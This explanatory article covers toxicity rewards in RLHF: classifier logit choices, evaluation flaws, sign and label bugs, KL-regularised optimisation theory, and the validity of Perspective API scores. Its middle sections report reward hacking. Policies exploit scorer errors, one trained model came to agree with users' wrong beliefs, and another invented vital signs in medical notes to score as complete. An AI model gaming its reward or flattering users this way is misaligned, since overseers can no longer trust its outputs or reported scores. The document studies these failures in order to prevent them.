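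Gaps this large are probably rare on ordinary text. Each training example pushes the two logits in opposite directions by the same amount, so their sum tends to stay near the value that the random starting weights gave it. In *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, Haroon, a learner on a DeepLearning.AI course that uses the neutral logit of a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as its reward, posted the logits for three sentences:

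| Text | Neutral logit (the reward) | Hate logit | Probability of neutral | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not hate you" | 4.62 | −4.20 | 0.99985 | 8.82 |
| "I hate you" | 4.71 | −4.15 | 0.99986 | 8.86 |
| "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta." | 4.31 | −3.66 | 0.99965 | 7.96 |

Each sentence's logits add up to between 0.42 and 0.65, so the neutral logit is close to half the log-odds, and the two measures rank the sentences in the same order. This may be why the guide's reward works at all. The classifier gets that order wrong, and changing the reward formula would not correct it. Still, the raw neutral logit is 0.09 higher for "I hate you" than for "I do not hate you", and about three quarters of that difference comes from the sum of the logits.

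Small differences like this matter most when none of the replies is toxic. In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, another learner on the course looked for the summary whose reward had risen most after training. It had risen by about 0.6, but both the old and new versions were harmless explanations that Alice could not visit someone because of an illness. By comparison, the death threat in Haroon's table scores only 0.31 below "I do not hate you".

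The classifier may also be right about "I hate you". According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the classifier's definition of hate is abusive speech that targets group characteristics such as religion or gender, and the sentence mentions no group. The guide's labels, "neutral" and "toxic", suggest a broader property than the one the classifier learned.

Subtracting the toxic logit from the neutral one would remove the unconstrained part of the reward. The designer would then have to choose $\beta$ again, because the log-odds vary about twice as much as the raw logit. A unit test can detect the original mistake by adding 10 to both logits and checking that the reward stays the same. The probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all pass this test, but the raw logit fails because it rises by 10.

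### The guide's results

Hugging Face gave each model toxic comments, had it write 30 more tokens, and scored 400 samples before training and 400 after. Its guide gives the means and standard deviations of the scores. If the samples are independent, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations before and after training, the standard error of the change in the mean is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/400}$.

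| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.1627 | 0.1148 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.1884 | 0.0916 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.1699 | 0.1510 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The drop for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is about five times its standard error, and the drop for the smallest model is about 2.5 times. For the largest model, the drop is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Hugging Face also describes this drop as less clear.

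Both versions of each model continued the same comments, so treating the samples as independent may overstate the standard errors. But for the largest model's drop to reach two standard errors, the scores before and after training would need a correlation of about 0.8, which seems unlikely when the software draws 30 tokens at random. With independent samples, reaching two standard errors would take about 1,900 samples per model. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, and Hugging Face published only its best models.

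The same calculation can explain why a learner reported, in *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, that training had raised mean toxicity from 0.027 to 0.044. The log covers 11 iterations. If each one scored a single summary, the standard error is 0.021, which is again larger than the change.

### Which classifier measured the improvement

A falling toxicity score is better evidence of less toxic output if it comes from a classifier that wasn't used in training. The guide says only that it used the toxicity metric from Hugging Face's evaluation library. By default, Hugging Face's *Toxicity detection measurement* uses the RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward, so the same classifier may have been used for both training and evaluation.

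They almost certainly didn't. The evaluation script in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023) loads a different classifier. Its other settings match the guide's, with 400 samples, 30 new tokens and toxic comments from the same dataset. The guide also links to a modified copy of the metric that looks for a label called "offensive" by default, and the script's classifier has that label.

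However, the new classifier detects offensive language in Danish, according to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, and the guide's models generated English text. In Hugging Face's documentation for the metric, the RoBERTa classifier gives "she went to the library" a score of 0.0002 and "he is a douchebag" 0.8564, while the Danish classifier gives them 0.0176 and 0.0203. The Danish classifier isn't very accurate in Danish either, with an F1 of 0.49 for offensive texts according to DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection*.

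The evaluation was therefore independent of the reward, but it is poor evidence about toxicity in English. The drop for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is too large to be sampling noise, so training changed the text in some way that affects the Danish classifier's scores. The policy may have used fewer of the English swear words that also appear in Danish comments, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

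### The sign error of 2019

A reward can measure the right quantity and still have the wrong sign. Ziegler and colleagues describe a case from their work on cheerful continuations of fiction. For each continuation, the software computed the full reward

$$R = r - \beta k, \qquad k = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the average of $k$ is the KL distance from the starting model. Someone introduced a bug while reorganising the code that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say this would usually produce incoherent text, which makes sense if "the reward" means all of $R$. Maximising $-R$ means maximising $-r + \beta k$, so the KL penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from normal English.

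But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips cancelled out for the KL term and left only $r$ reversed. The table shows the full reward for each combination of flips when $r = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $k = 2$.

| Signs in the code | Training maximises | Value in the example | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $r - \beta k$ | 0.8 | Fluent and cheerful |
| Full reward flipped | $-r + \beta k$ | −0.8 | Incoherent |
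| Only the KL penalty flipped | $r + \beta k$ | 1.2 | Incoherent, with high scores from the reward model |
| Both flipped | $-r - \beta k$ | −1.2 | Fluent, with the lowest possible scores |

The instructions told human labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, so the reward model learned to give such text the lowest scores. The policy, now trained to minimise that score while staying fluent, quickly came to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

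The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeller stop the process. Either flip alone would probably have produced gibberish, which is useless but much less offensive. If a reward model's sign is wrong but the KL penalty still works, the result is worse when the reward model is more accurate at identifying the worst text.

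A unit test for this mistake needs only one reply with known numbers. With the values in the table, the code should return 0.8, and any of the other three values shows which signs are wrong. Checking only that the average reward rises during training would not catch the mistake, because the reward would also rise with the signs reversed.

### Swapped labels

Swapping the two labels reverses $r$ but doesn't change the KL penalty, so this mistake alone produces the objective from 2019. The guide's code takes the first of the classifier's two logits. If a designer switched to a classifier that lists "toxic" first, the same code would reward toxicity, and the policy would learn to write fluent, abusive text.

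Hugging Face's metric avoids this by looking up labels by name and stopping with an error if the name doesn't exist. In *The example script seems to not work*, ybelkada, whose account hosts the guide's trained models, reported this error after loading the Danish classifier, because the metric was looking for a different label. But the metric checks only the name, so with the label set to "offensive", the Danish classifier scores English text without any error.

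A better test is to score some plainly harmless and plainly toxic texts and require a large gap between them. Checking only that the toxic texts score higher isn't enough, because the Danish classifier scores "he is a douchebag" as more offensive than "she went to the library" by only 0.003. Requiring a gap of 0.5 would rule out that classifier and would also catch swapped labels. The test set should include negations, since Haroon's example shows that a classifier can separate some pairs widely and still get "I do not hate you" wrong.

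### Mistakes in the text the classifier receives

The designer also has to make sure the classifier scores the right text. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately scored the opening and the continuation together. The opening was 32 to 64 tokens long and the policy added 24, so the policy wrote 27% to 43% of the scored text. Scoring both together is reasonable for judging the style of a whole passage, but not for judging toxicity when the prompt contains insults, as the angry customer's complaint did.

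Code meant to remove the prompt can fail without raising an error. The script by younesbelkada looks for an exact copy of the prompt in the output and deletes it. If the software changes even one space when converting tokens back to text, the script finds no match, and the toxic comment stays in the text that the classifier scores. It is safer to remove the prompt's tokens by position before converting the output to text.

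If a reward should depend only on the reply, the designer can test it by scoring the same reply after a polite prompt and after an abusive one. The two rewards should be identical. If the classifier is meant to use the prompt as context, the rewards may differ, but a courteous reply should still score well after an abusive prompt.

Like Perspective, the Danish classifier truncates its input. It accepts at most 512 tokens, and according to DaNLP, the software automatically cuts off anything longer. If the prompt comes first and fills the limit, the classifier never receives the reply, so every reply to that prompt earns the same reward.

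A limit in the code may also have no effect. One line in the evaluation script looks like a 2,000-token cap on prompts, but it keeps the first 2,000 *texts* in a batch, and a batch contains only 64. One can test for truncation by adding an insult to the end of a harmless reply of the policy's maximum length and checking that the reward falls. If the classifier also receives the prompt, the test should use the longest prompt in the training set.

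Finally, replies that are empty or in the wrong format also need a reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. They had scaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs. If those scores roughly follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the starting model's continuations would score below −1. A policy writing one of these would get a higher reward by leaving out the full stop.

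A default reward of 0 for an empty reply is the worst possible score if the designer uses the probability of "non-toxic" as the reward, but the best possible if the designer uses the logarithm of that probability. Designers can catch this error by checking that an empty reply and a badly formatted one both score lower than an ordinary polite answer.

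## What theory predicts when one score is optimised

The reward formula and the KL coefficient $\beta$ together determine which policy maximises the training objective. That policy has an exact formula, so a designer can calculate how far a toxicity reward would push a model off topic if training worked perfectly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt. Take the starting model's probability for each reply $y$, multiply it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by whatever number $Z$ makes the results add up to 1:

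$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is an exponential tilt of the starting model. To check that it is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, and substitute that into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

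The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Some recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave out the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking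 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If the worse of two outputs has the higher reward, the optimal policy favours it by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward.

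### A relevant reply and an off-topic one

Suppose the starting model has two ways of answering the customer whose refund is late. It gives a relevant reply with probability 0.99 and an off-topic pleasantry with probability 0.01. The relevant reply has a 0.90 chance of being non-toxic and the pleasantry a 0.999 chance, and the classifier estimates both correctly. The starting odds of the pleasantry are 1 to 99, and the tilt multiplies them by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$, where the lead is the pleasantry's reward minus the relevant reply's.

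| Reward | $\beta$ | Lead of the pleasantry | Odds multiplied by | Share of the pleasantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.099 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| Logarithm of the probability | 1 | 0.104 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| Log-odds | 1 | 4.71 | 111 | 53% |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.099 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.099 | about 20,000 | 99.5% |

The second row is a useful benchmark because it is equivalent to drawing replies from the starting model and throwing away the toxic ones, which is all that many designers want. Its reward is the logarithm of a reply's chance of being non-toxic, so with $\beta = 1$ the tilt multiplies the reply's starting probability by that chance. This filtering barely changes how often the model goes off topic.

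Optimising the log-odds at $\beta = 1$ has a much larger effect, cutting the share of toxic replies from 9.9% to 4.8% but also the share of relevant replies from 99% to 47%. Optimising the probability at $\beta = 0.01$ leaves only 0.15% of replies toxic and only 0.5% relevant. The scorer makes no mistake in any row, so this is a failure of omission.

With a reward between 0 and 1, unlike the log-odds, two replies can differ by at most 1, but how much protection this gives depends on $\beta$. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, by 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. Dividing $\beta$ by 100 has the same effect as multiplying every reward by 100. The raw neutral logit has no bound, and part of it doesn't depend on the classification.

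By the same arithmetic, the KL penalty is much larger for gibberish than for a change of subject. If the starting model does something 1% of the time and the tuned policy always does it, the KL distance is $\log 100$, or 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful text move about twice as far. Always writing one particular string of 30 tokens, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 under the starting model, gives a distance of 207. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is then 20.7, more than any reward between 0 and 1 could offset.

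Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all lead to the same choice. It picks the pleasantry whenever it is among the n replies, which happens 15% of the time for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100.

### How a small average error becomes a large one

The formula also shows why a good validation result can mislead. Suppose a scorer is exactly right except on one text in 1,000, which should get the same reward as the rest but gets 2 points more. Its mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.004. At $\beta = 0.25$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the overrated texts by $e^8$, so they make up 75% of the best policy's output.

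*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting where the tilt could be computed exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and could give only the correct answer or the user's. The scorer rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising at $\beta = 0.25$, in the notation used here, raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

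They then corrected the scorer with true labels. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model, the error was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and provided no information about the wrong ones. With 256 labels on answers drawn from a distribution that favours those optimisation would produce, the error fell to 2.1%.

A second experiment used a single-property scorer for the completeness of medical notes. The scorer gave credit for recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the scoring instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained a policy against the revised scorer. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the starting model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the other distribution. A language model checked the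 notes in place of physicians.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a trade-off in choosing $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the highest true reward, but it also magnifies the effect of whatever the reward model has failed to learn. The analysis assumes normally distributed inputs and a true reward that depends on one direction in the input space, so it supports the existence of a best $\beta$ but can't give its value for a language model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds a similar optimum for a softened version of best-of-n when the scorer is imperfect.

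### Objectives that leave out what people care about

The two-reply example gives relevance no weight, so the policy sacrifices it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that attributes omitted from the objective fall to their minimum if the optimisation converges. The proof assumes that a shared constraint, such as limited time or attention, prevents the attributes from all increasing indefinitely, and that increasing any attribute the objective includes always raises the objective.

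An optimiser finishes only when every attribute the score omits is at its minimum. Until then, it can reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one the score includes.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. None can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective counts only the first two, and the system starts with 1 for each of those and 7 for each of the others. As the optimiser shifts resources to the first two, true value rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0. The measured objective rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

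The minimum may be tolerable, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which true value ends up below any chosen level, whichever optimisation method the designer uses. First, every state of the world far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or very undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Toxicity may not meet these assumptions. Politeness and relevance don't compete for resources as two uses of a screen do, and a reply can easily have plenty of both. The trade-off probably appears only near the top of the scale. A reply about the refund has to mention the delay and the complaint, and a classifier may give those words a slightly lower probability of being non-toxic than it would give a sentence about tulips. This small difference matters if the reward is the log-odds, or if it is the probability and $\beta$ is small.

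Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the optimiser to hold the omitted attributes constant, which makes any gain on a suitably chosen objective a real gain. The KL penalty is a rough attempt at this, but it limits change in every direction, including useful ones. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. In their model, this guarantees improvement if each round of optimisation is short enough and the optimiser doesn't waste resources.

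In their survey, Wang and colleagues hypothesise more broadly that compressing many aims into one number gives very different outputs the same score, and that optimisation then favours whichever of them is easiest to produce. A toxicity score is designed to compress aims in this way.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but a designer who plans to stop early needs to know what happens along the way. Gao and colleagues measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its score, which they called the gold reward, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models.

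Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ is the early rate of gain and $b$ is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, which for best-of-n is at $d = a/2b$. The whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain has disappeared at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. The score that the policy is trained on keeps rising throughout, so the peak isn't visible in the training log.

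These curves were fitted to data rather than derived from a theory. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its gold reward fell. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

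Random noise in the scorer would not explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The true reward then keeps rising with the score on average, though more slowly. If the two variances are equal, it rises by half a point for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extrapolation.

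A toxicity scorer should have curves of this general kind, but we can't take its values of $a$ and $b$ from these experiments, because the gold reward measured overall quality and the reward models were trained on the starting policy's own outputs. A toxicity scorer trained on news-site comments has learned from text that is less similar to the text it has to judge.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a case where the KL penalty fails altogether. They write the score as the true value plus an error, and their results depend on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

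A light-tailed error might exceed $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and a heavy-tailed one with probability $1/x^3$. The chance of an error above 10 is then 1 in 22,000 in the light-tailed case and 1 in 1,000 in the heavy-tailed case. For an error above 100, the chances are about 1 in $10^{43}$ and 1 in a million.

Suppose a policy produces texts whose scores have an error above some threshold just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10. These texts are no better than the others. The table gives the KL distance the policy has to move.

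| Error above | Share of outputs | KL distance, light-tailed | KL distance, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.02 |

In the light-tailed case, gaining 10 points requires a KL distance of at least 7.6. In the heavy-tailed case, the distance required falls towards zero as the errors become rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can be essentially no better than the starting model. The exponential tilt also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows faster than the tail shrinks, which makes $Z$ infinite.

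They also show that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ makes the best policy's true value grow without limit.

The negative theorem proves that worthless high-scoring policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL distance, which could still bring real gains. The theorem also doesn't apply to a bounded reward, such as the probability of "non-toxic". Log-odds are unbounded, so the theorem could apply to them if their errors are heavy-tailed, which depends on the classifier.

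The evidence on actual reward models is mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings. If a policy used the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of 13. Neither model scored toxicity, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

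Light tails alone do not guarantee that optimising the score will raise the true value. Gao and colleagues found falling gold reward with reward models that probably had light tails too. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of the true value. In their example, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad texts but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. The scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Yet almost all texts with extremely high scores are middling ones with large positive errors, because such errors are more common than excellent texts. A toxicity scorer that is accurate on clear insults and erratic on bland text could have this problem.

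### Changing the reward or the penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, this is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

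The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a rare text with a huge ratio adds little to it. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so the same text adds much more. The best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence multiplies starting probabilities by a power of how far the reward exceeds some threshold, rather than by an exponential. For many heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence also caps how far the average score can rise, but the cap doesn't guarantee anything about true quality.

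In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the size of every score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the scores in the same order but made the tails of their distribution heavy. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score mostly rose and levelled off.

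Reshaping the reward is another option. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then flatten. They subtract the score of a reference reply and apply the sigmoid function, so the reward is $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. After one pass through the training data, a judge preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 70.8% of the time, after adjusting for length, compared with 0.1% for the policy trained on the unchanged reward.

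Limiting the reward was not enough to produce this result. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the mean gave a figure of 0%, possibly because the mean rises during training and the limit rises with it. During training, a second network called the critic estimates future reward. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict. This theorem concerns the critic's stability and does not address whether the reward measures the right thing. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic.

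The advice may not carry over to toxicity. The probability of "non-toxic" is already a sigmoid that flattens near 1, where most replies score. Subtracting a reference score moves the steepest part of the curve to the reference reply. In the two-reply example, if the relevant reply is the reference and $r$ is the log-odds, the relevant reply's reward is 0.5 and the pleasantry's is 0.991. The pleasantry's lead grows from 0.099 to 0.491, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its share rises from 2.6% to 58%. Subtracting a reference score is therefore a good way to keep improving replies if a higher score always means a better reply, but a bad one if the starting model is already polite enough.

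### What the formulas cannot supply

Every prediction here depends on quantities that must be measured, most importantly the size of the scorer's errors on the texts that the optimised policy would write. Few validation tables will show that a classifier overrates a text by 0.05, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the error alone multiplies the text's odds by 148.

Theory also can't predict whether training will find the scorer's errors. Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the policy writes. In a run of two million replies, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, a pleasantry that appears in 1% of replies would come up about 20,000 times even if it never became more common. A text with a probability of one in a billion would have only a 0.2% chance of appearing at all. It might still become likely if partly similar texts also score well and training moves towards it in small steps. Whether that happens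 depends on the scorer, the starting model and the learning algorithm.

An error in the scores can do harm even if it attracts the policy only temporarily. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses bad outputs that score above the policy's current average but below the best output. The best policy would avoid them, but training can stall near them for a long time. If the designer stops the run during such a stall, the resulting policy will not be the one the exponential tilt predicts.

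## Whether toxicity scores measure toxicity

Theory can predict how much damage a scoring error will do, but only tests of real scorers can establish how large the errors are. Perspective API is the toxicity scorer that researchers have tested most. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 241 papers by how they used it. In 83 papers, Perspective was one of the classifiers being tested. Of the rest, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data, while 18 were critiques. Scoring errors can distort the findings of the 140 papers that used Perspective for evaluation, study or filtering.

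### Rudeness and its substitutes

Jigsaw designed Perspective to detect toxicity, which in practice is close to rudeness. Researchers have also used the score to measure hate speech, political incivility, severity and harm. The same text can rate very differently on each of these.

| Quantity | Question | How it differs from rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Does the text attack people for a characteristic such as religion? | "People of that faith should not be allowed to vote" is hateful but contains no rude words |
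| Political incivility | Does the text break the norms of political debate? | Some definitions include calm demands to silence an opponent |
| Severity | How bad is the text? | A sarcastic remark and a death threat can both be certain to offend |
| Harm | What does the text do to people? | Courteous instructions for making a poison are harmful |

Hartmann and colleagues found that some papers use Perspective's toxicity score to measure toxic language, as Jigsaw intended. Others use its separate score for identity attacks as a proxy for hate speech, and usually acknowledge the difference. A third group uses the toxicity score to measure hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models, without mentioning any mismatch.

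The score is a weak measure of toxicity even as Jigsaw defines it. Annotators could apply either half of the published definition on its own, and it is doubtful that toxic comments drive people away, as one half says. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than others.

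These results show that the effect of a toxic comment depends on who reads it. A scorer that receives only the text can't measure that effect well, which is a problem if its score is used as a measure of harm. The results don't quite refute the definition, because people can stay on a platform after leaving one discussion, and average engagement can rise while the targets of abuse go silent.

The service had separate scores for relevance. Google's reference documentation lists "off topic" and "unsubstantial" (meaning trivial) as attributes distinct from toxicity.

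### Hate speech, counterspeech and identity

Researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Utrecht and Sheffield built a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, Perspective recognised only 66% of the hateful sentences that used a slur. It correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of counterspeech, meaning comments that denounce hate, when the comments quoted the hateful remark or referred to it directly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later study by Gligorić and colleagues (2024) that also found counterspeech labelled as hateful.

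This is plainly wrong as a judgement about hate speech, but less clearly wrong as one about toxicity, because a quoted slur can upset readers whatever the writer's purpose. Penalising quoted slurs is still a bad property in a reward. If a user asks a chatbot whether a colleague's remark was racist, a good answer might have to repeat the remark and explain what is wrong with it, but a policy trained on this score would get a higher reward for avoiding the subject.

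A Jigsaw presentation on naively trained toxicity models includes scores that no reasonable definition of toxicity would justify. The sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82. A sentence stating that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. To rebalance the training data, Jigsaw added 4,620 non-toxic examples to the original 127,820.

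Borkan and colleagues found that later versions did better on such sentences, but the problem didn't disappear. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective too often flagged African-American English and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed, while it missed hate speech against marginalised groups. A scorer that relies on surface features will make both errors, because it gives high scores to harmless sentences that contain certain words and low scores to attacks that avoid them.

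The errors also vary by language. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If the reward were one minus toxicity, the Hindi insult would get 0.90 and the English one 0.03, so a multilingual policy could avoid nearly all of the penalty by switching to Hindi. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Hindi as a supported language, and newer versions may handle this word better. Another study found the opposite error for German text, which received higher scores than comparable text in other languages.

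Outsiders can measure these differences, but they can't tell whether a bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw, because Jigsaw didn't document who annotated the data for Perspective.

### Political incivility

Political scientists often mean more by incivility than rude wording. *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media* (Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes impoliteness from political intolerance and presents a dataset of 13,000 political tweets labelled with this distinction. Training a scorer to detect rudeness does not train it to detect polite intolerance. In a talk summarised by Snurb (2024) in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*, Patrícia Rossini criticised incivility research for concentrating on blatant forms such as name-calling and profanity, and said that tools like Perspective tend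 to do the same.

Some researchers deliberately choose the narrower meaning. *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) defines incivility by disrespectful tone and word choice, including insults, profanity and racist terms, and measures it with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the papers that don't state the mismatch. That seems a little harsh, since the paper quotes Perspective's definition and gives its own, and the two overlap heavily. Whether the score captures even this kind of incivility is an empirical question.

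Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested it on tweets by members of the US Congress, using human coding of incivility as the standard. Hartmann and colleagues report that F1 was at most 0.33, whatever threshold the researchers chose. If precision and recall were both 0.33, about two thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil, and about two thirds of the uncivil tweets would not be flagged.

F1 tends to be lower when the thing to detect is rare, which could explain some of the low figure. Flagging every tweet gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $b$, the share of tweets that are uncivil. F1 is then $2b/(1+b)$. This can't exceed 0.33 either, so at most about 20% of the tweets were uncivil. But toxic comments made up only about 10% of the data on which Faal and colleagues' classifier reached 0.89. Their task was easier in other ways, because the data left out borderline comments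 and the training and test labels came from the same annotation scheme. A mismatch between toxicity and incivility is therefore probably part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the two F1 figures how large a part.

Perspective's scores also match people's ratings poorly for television news. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared the two for American news programmes. The correlation was 0.51 for segments and 0.29 for transcripts, so the scores accounted for about 26% and 8% of the variation in the ratings. The scores responded to differences in incivility only among segments that people rated six or higher. Perspective also wrongly scored PBS as significantly more uncivil than MSNBC. This kind of error is worse for a social scientist than random noise, because it doesn't average out in a larger sample.

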